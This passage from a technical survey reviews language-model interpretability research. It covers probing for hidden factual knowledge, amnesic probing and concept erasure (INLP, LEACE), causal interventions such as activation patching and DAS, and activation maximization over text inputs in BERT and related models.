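Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, which they got by sampling more randomly. If one labels a model's ordinary answers as right or wrong, the right ones come mostly from familiar questions and the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, so a probe can succeed by telling the two kinds of question apart. They also removed training questions that appeared in the test. For marriages, they made sure that nobody who was the subject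 of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the other way round.

One example question given to Gemma is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
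| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually say "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" never came up in 1,000 samples, yet the probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so by the definition Gemma knows the answer perfectly. However, the probe scores all six answers below 0.5, so as a true-or-false classifier it would have rejected them all. "Perfect knowledge" here means a perfect ranking, which can depend on scores as close as 0.080 and 0.065.

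The probe had the highest average $K$ for all four relations in all three models. Its average relative advantage over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external method. Models can evidently recognize some answers that they are unlikely to produce, and this part of the gap can be detected without a probe.

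For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once. This figure falls to 7.2% if we count only questions where no correct answer came up in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

The practical gain is smaller than the 40% figure. The models' top answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the samples where it was missing raised it to 32.0%. A perfect judge would have reached 44.3% without the added answers, so the probe often chose a wrong answer when the samples included a correct one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had guessed many of these correct answers.

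The comparison is not quite even, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores had no training. Training could help a probe guess common answers. In Zhong and colleagues' data, one record label was the answer to 37.5% of the questions about record labels, and a prompt trained on a network with random weights learned to produce it. Simple guessing should help Gekhman and colleagues' probe less, because they removed questions that contain their own answer and most of their wrong answers are plausible by the model's own estimates. But they didn't run the probe on a network with random weights, which would have measured how much guessing still helps.

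### What later tests add

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most "hidden" knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already gave an AUC of 0.887. The model scored "yes" higher than "no" on every question, but usually by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. Adjusting only the threshold between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

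This explanation doesn't apply directly to *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a threshold doesn't change. Another of their findings may be more relevant. When the model had to reply with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", the output scores sometimes ranked almost everything backwards. Gekhman and colleagues' best external method also used letters, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. It worked fairly well, so its ranking can't have been almost entirely backwards, but using words might have narrowed the gap.

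A second doubt is whether the probe needs the model's own hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's representations or another model's. Overall, the other model's representations worked about as well, in part because models tend to fail on the same questions; on factual questions, the models agreed about 80% of the time. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own representations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. So a model's hidden states contain some information specific to its own factual memory, but a probe predicts errors mostly from how hard the question is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states likewise improved predictions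 of correctness by about three percentage points at most over features of the prompt, and made them slightly worse on obscure topics.

Work on reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer, further supports the idea that models store facts they rarely produce. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using simple factual questions that need no deduction. Given up to 100 attempts per question, the models answered more questions correctly with reasoning on, in some cases nearly twice as many. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on the four relations from *Inside-Out* rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. The rest of the benefit came largely from recalling related facts,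 which made the answer easier to retrieve.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also identifies recall as the bottleneck. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in any context, such as the text that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model can answer questions about it however they are worded. Both studies rely on outputs, so they can include closed models, whose hidden states outside researchers can't probe. For the same reason, they can't show that the facts a model recovers by reasoning are the ones a probe would have ranked first. Studies of what models know also rarely check what the models saw in training, as *LUMOS* (2026) objects, so there is little direct evidence of where those facts came from.

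## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may decode tense from a network's representations and pass every control even if the network's output does not depend on information about tense. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed how easily this happens in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on tasks for which a property was useless and then probing for it.

### Information that the task does not need

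Their task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense never varied and couldn't help a network choose the answer. They built similar datasets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full dataset. Each network compressed a sentence into one vector, either by summing its word embeddings or with an LSTM.

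The probe identified tense about equally well in both cases. With summed embeddings, its accuracy was 82.4% after ordinary training and 82.2% after training on past-tense pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With the last state of an LSTM, the figures were 80.4% and 78.4%.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When the embeddings started from random values, probes got only 61% to 64% of tenses right, but again accuracy hardly depended on whether the task could involve tense. The datasets probably still contained some present-tense sentences that should have been excluded, because a parser supplied the labels and its tense labels agreed with Conneau and colleagues' only 89% of the time.

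Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. The "sentences" were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the second followed from the first if both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect its presence from an LSTM's vector with accuracy well above chance. Smaller vectors retained less of this irrelevant information, although the networks did the task equally well. Training apparently doesn't force a network with spare capacity to discard information the task doesn't require.

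### Better trees without better grammar

These networks were small and old-fashioned even in 2020. A related question for modern models is whether those in which probes find the most accurate parse trees also have the best grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. Twenty-one were left-to-right models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, and the rest were relatives of BERT or of T5, which takes one text as input and generates another.

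They trained three syntactic probes on each model: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that may only rotate the representation and rescale its coordinates, and the head-word probe, which picks each word's head and so also recovers the direction of the edge. After choosing the best layer on the Penn Treebank, they applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and scored the trees. They compared these scores with the share of BLiMP's minimal pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

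Each slope in the table is the average rise in BLiMP accuracy, in points, when the probe's score is one point higher. The adjusted $R^2$ is the share of the differences between models that the probe's score explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative.

| Probe | Slope, all of BLiMP | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ | Slope, subject–verb agreement | Slope, filler–gap dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
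| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | −0.108 | −0.028 |
| Rotated and rescaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | −0.119 | −0.100 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.205 | −0.125 |

None of these slopes is statistically significant. Of BLiMP's 13 groups of phenomena, only anaphor agreement, which concerns words like "himself" and "themselves", had a significant relationship with a syntactic probe. Even this may be due to chance, because the score of a control probe that should have little to do with syntax significantly predicted how well models handle irregular verb forms. Agarwal and colleagues trained the control probe to predict how similar in meaning two words of the same part of speech are.

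Results on individual sentences suggested the same. On four especially hard datasets, the researchers checked only whether the probe had found the one edge that should matter, such as the edge between subject and verb. On three of the four, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only about 40% to 60% of the sentences, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

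This is good evidence against ranking models by their probe scores, but weaker evidence that models ignore syntactic information. Most of the models do well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to explain, and a model could rely on trees that differ from the annotators'. The study is also observational, like most in Graichen and colleagues' review, and an intervention is needed to find out what a particular model relies on.

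### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses probes to intervene on a model's representations. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, deleting part-of-speech information from its representations should make its predictions worse.

The deletion starts with an ordinary linear probe. If the probe reads the property along a direction $w$ of length 1, the part of the representation $h$ that lies along $w$ is $(w \cdot h)\,w$, and subtracting it gives

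$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w .$$

Now $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every word, so this probe gives the same output for all of them. With several classes, the probe has a weight matrix $W$, and the projection $P = I - W^{+}W$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, removes all the probe's directions at once. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains another probe on the projected vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

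Suppose representations have only two coordinates, the first for number (positive if plural) and the second for animacy (positive for living things). "Sailors" is at $(3, 1)$ and "sailor" at $(-3, 1)$. If a probe for number has $w = (1, 0)$, projecting out that direction moves both words to $(0, 1)$. Their representations no longer distinguish singular from plural, but the second coordinate still marks both as animate.

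Any large change to a representation is likely to worsen a model's predictions, whatever it removes, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. They applied both deletions to the last layer of the smaller BERT, which has 768 coordinates, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, it was right about 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are in percent.

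| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
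| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest result is for the 12 broad parts of speech, where removing the property lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. For dependency labels, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, which left so little of the representation that even the random deletion severely damaged BERT's predictions. The starts and ends of phrases are easy to decode, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information.

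In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its initial accuracy was so high. In training, however, it has to predict hidden words. With the words hidden, removing the broad parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Removing phrase boundaries lowered it by at most 1.5 points. The main results therefore also hold for the task BERT was trained on.

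With the words hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but by only 9 points on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. These results make sense because part of speech is most of the information needed to predict "and", while predicting a particular noun requires much more.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property ($p = 0.87$), and concluded that ordinary probing doesn't show how important a property is. But with only six properties, a rank correlation has to be almost 0.9 to be significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure, since the probe's 93.5% on types of name is only 7 points better than always giving the most common label. Subtracting that baseline from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation to 0.77. This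 figure is no more trustworthy, because removing the properties with many classes also removed the most directions. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can leave information unused at the point where a probe decodes it.

BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a lower layer and let the model continue, later layers often recovered it. With the words visible, deleting the broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered a probe's accuracy on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. The layers where each property mattered most for word prediction only partly match Tenney and colleagues' pipeline. With the words visible, types of name mattered most in the last layers, roughly as the pipeline suggests. But parts of speech, which the pipeline places early,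 also mattered most late, at layer 11 of 12, although probes could read them easily at every layer.

### Removing the wrong direction

Amnesic probing assumes that the direction a probe finds represents only the property being probed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this is often false, even when the property has its own coordinate that is enough to predict it perfectly.

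The two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a probe is trained on the six nouns in the table below. A probe that reads only the first coordinate gets the grammatical number of all six right, and the noun nearest its boundary is 1 away. A probe that reads the slanted direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ also gets all six right, but the smallest distance is 1.25. Many linear classifiers, including the support vector machines that Elazar and colleagues used, are fitted to maximize the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Such a probe uses the slanted direction, because the two nouns nearest the boundary happen to be a plural person and a singular thing.

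| Noun | Original | After removing $(1, 0)$ | After removing $(0.8, 0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| sailors | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| sailor | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1.56, 2.08) |
| keys | (3, −1) | (0, −1) | (1.56, −2.08) |
| key | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| passengers | (1, 0.75) | (0, 0.75) | (0, 0) |
| hatch | (−1, −0.75) | (0, −0.75) | (0, 0) |

A later part of the model might read only the second coordinate to decide whether a noun is animate, and never use number. After the slanted projection, it would classify "sailors" as inanimate and "key" as animate, because among the first four nouns that coordinate now gives number instead of animacy. A researcher would see the decisions about animacy get worse and wrongly conclude that they had depended on number. Another round of INLP would remove the one remaining direction and leave every noun at $(0, 0)$.

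Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem in trained networks. They first trained classifiers on data in which a given property never varied, so the classifiers provably had no reason to use it. One of these judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of words like "no" and "never", which are common in contradictions. INLP should not have affected such a classifier, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever the property was correlated with the right answer in the data that guided the removal. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, since in an artificial task the classifier depended on the property more after some rounds of removal than before.

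Random directions do not control for this, because they have no particular tendency to overlap with features required for the task. In a second, more relevant control, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model as extra inputs, retrained its final step, and checked whether word prediction recovered. In the experiment with visible words, accuracy returned to 97.3% for the broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so deleting the dependency labels had clearly removed other information too. Recovery is less conclusive than a failure to recover, because the true label is a strong hint about a hidden word and can make up for other losses. With the words hidden, giving back the broad parts of speech raised accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%.

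### Erasure in closed form

INLP's collateral damage comes partly from its many rounds. *LEACE* (2023) replaces them with a single formula, which rests on a simple theorem. A linear classifier can do no better than ignore the representation, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss, exactly when the average representation is the same for every class. To erase number, it is therefore enough to make the average singular and the average plural vector equal. Many edits would do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least on average:

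$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all representations, and $W$ is now a matrix that rescales the data to vary equally in every direction. $P$ then keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$. Making the averages of $k$ classes equal requires removing at most $k - 1$ directions, so 12 parts of speech require removing at most 11, whereas INLP removed 264.

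In the example, LEACE moves "sailors" to about $(-0.33, 0.64)$ and "keys" to $(0.65, -1.25)$. All six nouns keep the right sign for animacy, and the average plural and the average singular are both at $(0, 0)$. The animacy values change somewhat because no method can erase everything that predicts number and leave animacy untouched if the two are correlated in the data. Even after the ideal removal of $(1, 0)$, the plural nouns would still be slightly more animate on average than the singular ones, so a classifier could still learn a little about number.

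The guarantee is also narrower than "perfect erasure" suggests, because it covers only linear classifiers and the later layers of a model are not linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. Some accuracy can also survive erasure. For example, classifying nouns as plural when their second coordinate is positive gets four of the six erased nouns right. A newer method, SPLINCE, keeps LEACE's guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the labels of the main task.

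*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared LEACE and INLP with mean projection, another one-step method that equalizes the class averages. In two of three cases, deleting random directions damaged the main task more than INLP did, so by Elazar and colleagues' own standard there was no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with LEACE or mean projection, and models also recovered better from these methods when given the labels back. The two performed about equally well, and the paper recommends trying mean projection first because it needs less computation. INLP results, including those for BERT above, are therefore worth repeating with a more precise eraser before anyone relies on their exact size.

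### Grammatical number in BERT

Many kinds of information contribute to word prediction, so it is hard to use it to test whether a model uses one particular property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used a task that requires the property being tested. To choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", BERT needs the grammatical number of "keys". They removed number from BERT's representations and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement.

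Removing the linear encoding of grammatical number from BERT's representations made agreement worse, so BERT relies on that encoding. BERT also encodes grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs. A researcher who trains a probe on nouns and deletes the direction it finds from verbs could therefore wrongly conclude that number doesn't matter. Removing number at different layers and positions showed in which layers the information passes from the noun to its verb, which a probe's accuracy at each layer would not reveal.

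If a deletion changes the output, the output must depend on something in the edited vectors. Attributing the change to grammatical number requires further evidence that the edit removed little else. That explanation is more plausible if the task depends on number, or if the edit affects only the choice between singular and plural verbs. Even then, the edit may have produced vectors unlike any the later layers received in training, and those layers may have handled them badly for reasons unrelated to grammar.

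A deletion that has no effect is just as ambiguous. The model may not use the property, or it may read it in a nonlinear form that the eraser missed, get the same information from another token, or rebuild it in a later layer. *LEACE* addresses the last possibility with concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn.

### Pushing along a probe's direction

Researchers can also add a direction instead of deleting it. If a probe uses the direction $w$ to identify the right answer, then replacing $h$ with $h + \lambda w$ should make the model more likely to give that answer. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this on six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight published snapshots from throughout each model's training. For comparison, Xun moved the same representations equally far along random directions.

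Probes could read the target variable from the earliest snapshot, after 1,000 training steps, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the AUC of the output scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the end. Pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot. It made the right answer more likely in one and less likely in four, all within the first 2,000 steps.

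Xun concludes that representations become readable long before they become causal. The results are a useful warning to anyone who plans to steer a model with a probe, but they don't establish a general order of development. If nothing had any effect, about two of the 48 comparisons would still cross the threshold by chance. For the two largest models, the noise level was higher than the biggest effect measured anywhere in the experiment. The tasks contrasted answer formats rather than grammar. A variable that is readable so early may also be detectable from surface features of the prompt, in which case an untrained network might pass the same test. The earliest snapshot in the study had already had 1,000 steps of training.

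### Swapping parts of two sentences

Swapping part of the model's internal state between two inputs avoids some of the problems of deleting or adding. Researchers run the model on two sentence openings that differ in a single respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". They then run the first again, replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding part from the second. If "is" becomes more likely as the next word, that part carries grammatical number to the output. The inserted values come from real text, so they are less likely to confuse later layers, although combining them with the rest of the first input's state is still artificial.

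Swapping can be limited to one direction. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the representations in the two sentences, the edited vector is

$$h_1' = h_1 + (w \cdot h_2 - w \cdot h_1)\,w,$$

which has the second sentence's value along $w$ and agrees with the first in every other respect. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used such swaps in *CausalGym* to compare methods of finding $w$, over a range of grammatical tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured the effect by the change in the odds between the two possible next words. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the right words for the first and second sentence, and $p'$ is the probability after the swap, the score for a pair is

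$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_2)}{p'(y_1)}\right).$$

Suppose "are" was nine times as likely as "is" before the swap and a third as likely as "is" afterwards. The score is then $\log(9 \times 3) \approx 3.3$, while a swap that changes nothing scores 0.

The most effective method was distributed alignment search, or DAS, which trains $w$ so that the swap itself changes the output. It did better than linear probes, which are trained only to predict the labels. The direction that best predicts a property may therefore not be the one that best controls the model's behaviour. But DAS is trained on the same kind of effect that the comparison measures. This raises a causal version of Hewitt and Liang's worry about probes, because a flexible search might find a direction that works for particular words but is not the one the model normally uses.

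In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested this by evaluating DAS on sentences with entirely new vocabulary. Its results varied considerably, while those of activation patching, which swaps a whole component's output and needs no training, were consistent. Kumon and Yanaka used patching to test whether different constructions share the same mechanisms in three Pythia and two Gemma 3 models.

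One set of seven constructions involved filler–gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" stands for something missing later in the sentence. A full stop can follow "The man knows who the teacher liked" because "who" is the object of "liked". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object such as "her". Kumon and Yanaka swapped activations between such pairs of sentences one component at a time, focusing on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another.

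In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads in the middle layers mattered for all the filler–gap constructions, from embedded questions to clefts such as "It was the man that the boss scared". Earlier layers process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later layers turn it into a prediction. The pattern was different for sentences about capital cities with a similar distance between the relevant words, so the heads don't simply connect distant words. Strengthening the activations of these components also improved the models' accuracy on tests of acceptability, which makes it more likely that the models normally use them to process these constructions.

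A second set of eight constructions concerned words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation. A sentence can begin with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". The important components varied between constructions, and Kumon and Yanaka found no shared mechanism. They suggest that the contexts that permit "any" depend on meaning as well as syntax and differ too much for the model to handle them all in the same way. A probe that could recognize all eight contexts might easily have led researchers to infer a shared mechanism.

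They also repeated the swaps on snapshots from training. The effects grew steadily, and faster for common constructions. Effects for embedded questions were close to their final strength by step 4,000, while those for the much rarer pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is ...") were still below theirs at step 10,000. In Xun's results on the same family of models, by contrast, pushing along a probe's direction had almost no effect even at the end of training. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an ineffective push may reflect the probe's direction more than whether the model uses its representations.

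## Text optimized to activate a neuron or direction

Probes, and the interventions based on them, start from a property that a researcher has chosen, such as grammatical number, and look for it in a model. Activation maximization works the other way round. It starts from a neuron or direction and looks for the input that makes it respond most, so in principle it could turn up a grammatical category that nobody thought to label. For a text of $n$ tokens, the problem is to find

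$$t^* = \arg\max_{t_1, \dots, t_n} a(t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

where each $t_i$ is a token from the model's vocabulary and $a$ is the activation of the chosen neuron, or $w \cdot h$ for a direction $w$. Trying every text is out of the question. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, which makes about $10^{54}$ texts of 12 tokens. With images, following the gradient makes such a search unnecessary.

### No word between "green" and "red"

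In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) investigated how to adapt this method to text. They point out that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red". The gradient shows how the activation would change if the embedding of "green" moved slightly, but the moved embedding would not correspond to any word.

One could optimize the embeddings without constraint and then replace each with the nearest real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this and found that the optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) The nearest word can therefore be so different from the optimized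 vector that it may not activate the neuron at all.

A better idea is to optimize the choice of word. Looking up an embedding is the same as computing $xM$, where $M$ is the matrix of all embeddings and $x$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for every other word. But $x$ can also contain fractions. With 0.7 for "green" and 0.3 for "red", the network receives a weighted average of the two embeddings, and the gradient can shift weight from one word to the other in small steps.

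The blend then has to become a word again. If the weights are unrestricted, some grow very large or negative, which never happens in training. A softmax prevents this, but the best input may still be a blend of many words. Poerner and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel-softmax trick. If $p$ holds the softmax weights for one position in the text, the network receives the embeddings blended with the weights

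$$\tilde{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p + g}{\tau}\right),$$

where each entry of $g$ is random noise, computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose that three words have the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Leaving out the noise, the temperature changes them as follows:

| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
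| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The temperature starts high, so that the network receives blends of words and the gradient is useful, and then falls slowly until nearly all the weight is on one word. The noise makes the search try other words. With this kind of noise, the probability that a word receives the largest weight equals its weight in $p$, so the second word in the example would receive the largest weight in 30% of draws.

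### Captions, umbrellas and function words

Poerner and colleagues tested the method on Imaginet, a small model that learns from captions of photographs. It has two recurrent networks, similar to LSTMs, which share word embeddings. One predicts the next word of the caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. For 160 randomly chosen neurons in the final layer, the researchers compared optimized five-word inputs with the five-word sequences in the captions that activated each neuron most. In both networks, the inputs found with Gumbel-softmax activated the neurons significantly more strongly than the caption sequences did. The three simpler methods (free embeddings, unrestricted weights and plain softmax) did worse.

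In the language network, each of these final neurons gives the score for one possible next word, which the table shows in quotation marks. The misspelling is in the model's own vocabulary.

| Neuron | Best text in the captions | Activation | Optimized text | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, no. 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball | 65.00 | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat | 75.30 |
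| Language, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| Language, "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |
| Language, "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |

The captions suggest that the visual neuron responds to a grammatical phrase about a goalkeeper, but its optimized input is a list of words about sport. Optimized inputs for the visual network rarely contain function words such as "a" or "under", so this network seems to ignore them. Searching the captions could not have shown this, since nearly every caption contains function words whether or not the network uses them. The optimized input for "race" mentions both horses and motorcycles, while the best caption text mentions only a horse.

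In the language network, some optimized inputs end in suitable function words, such as "under an" before "umbrella". The network has certainly learned more than a list of related words, because "under an" comes last, where it helps to predict "umbrella". Poerner and colleagues conclude that the network has learned some syntax, but captions must often contain "under an umbrella", and a network that had memorized common phrases would produce the same result. To show that the network has a category such as "determiner", one would have to replace "an" with other determiners and with words of other classes, and compare the activations.

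### Why the search failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same method to BERT. They started the search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, and they kept the special markers at the start and end of the input fixed. Since the search could change any of the words in between, it should have been able to improve on the corpus. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish. For other neurons, the search ended with a lower activation than it started with. It succeeded more often when it could change only one word, though still not reliably.

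Bäuerle and Wexler changed only one word, so they could try every word in the vocabulary and compare the best one with the search's result. For one neuron, the best word was "hands". The search had given "hands" a very low weight early on, when the input was still a blend of many words, evidently because the best word on its own can still contribute little to a blend. That weight could not recover as the temperature fell. The candidates left at the end were the word endings "-pile", "-gas" and "-gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

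Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the words with the closest embeddings, none of which was among its 30 most activating words. Gradient search relies on small steps in the right direction increasing the activation, so it is unlikely to find such an isolated peak. The same technique worked much better at reproducing the activations of a whole layer, so the failure has more to do with single neurons than with the relaxation itself.

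This neuron seems to detect the word "for" rather than prepositions in general, at least in that sentence. It responded to "for" but to none of its neighbours in embedding space. Words with similar embeddings often belong to the same part of speech, so a neuron for prepositions would probably have responded to some of those neighbours.

### Vectors that match no word

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, objected to requiring the optimized input to be a word. If the input that a neuron responds to most lies between words, or far from all of them, a method that accepts only words will miss it. Their method, feature textualization, lets the weights over BERT's vocabulary take any value, converts them into an ordinary 768-dimensional embedding, and measures how close that embedding is to real words.

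They applied the method to 924 neurons, a random tenth of those in each of BERT's 12 layers. The input was a single artificial word between the start and end markers. For comparison, they gave BERT every word in its vocabulary and recorded which one activated each neuron most.

| Average over 924 neurons | Optimized vector | Most activating word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |
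| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The optimized vectors activated the neurons 33 times as strongly as the best words did, a difference too large to be explained by their slightly greater length. They were also unlike any word. In BERT's embeddings, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit", so a similarity of 0.124 doesn't indicate a related meaning. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimized vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. For one neuron in the first layer, the three words nearest to the optimized vector were "fuscous", "sicilian" and "snails".

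Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT don't encode words, and that word-based interpretations capture only about 3% of what a neuron can do. The 3% figure is open to doubt because neurons never receive these artificial vectors in ordinary use, so their responses to them may be irrelevant to how BERT processes language. The vectors may be adversarial, exploiting some quirk of the network, like the noisy patterns that plain optimization produces for image networks. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest adding a penalty that pulls the vectors towards real words.

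Whether neurons encode grammatical categories remains open. A neuron that responded equally to all plural nouns would not encode any single word either. The inputs were also only one word long, so the experiment could not detect a neuron that responds to a relation between words, such as the one between a subject and its verb.

Since one neuron was not enough to recover a word, the researchers tried groups. They gave BERT 100 words, one at a time, and selected the $k$ neurons that responded most to each. They ranked neurons either by activation (the "absolute" version) or by activation as a share of the highest that any word could produce in that neuron (the "relative" version). They then optimized a vector to maximize the group's average activation and checked whether the nearest word was the original word.

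| Neurons in the group | Target word nearest, absolute | Target word nearest, relative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 48% |
| 250 | 36% | 67% |
| 450 | 53% | 65% |

The procedure is somewhat circular, as Baeumel and colleagues recognize, because they chose each group of neurons by its response to the word they then tried to recover. They meant it partly as a check that the method can produce a word when it should. The method passes that check, so the failure on single neurons is harder to blame on the optimization alone. With groups of ten, the method almost never recovered the word, even though choosing the neurons this way should have favoured success.

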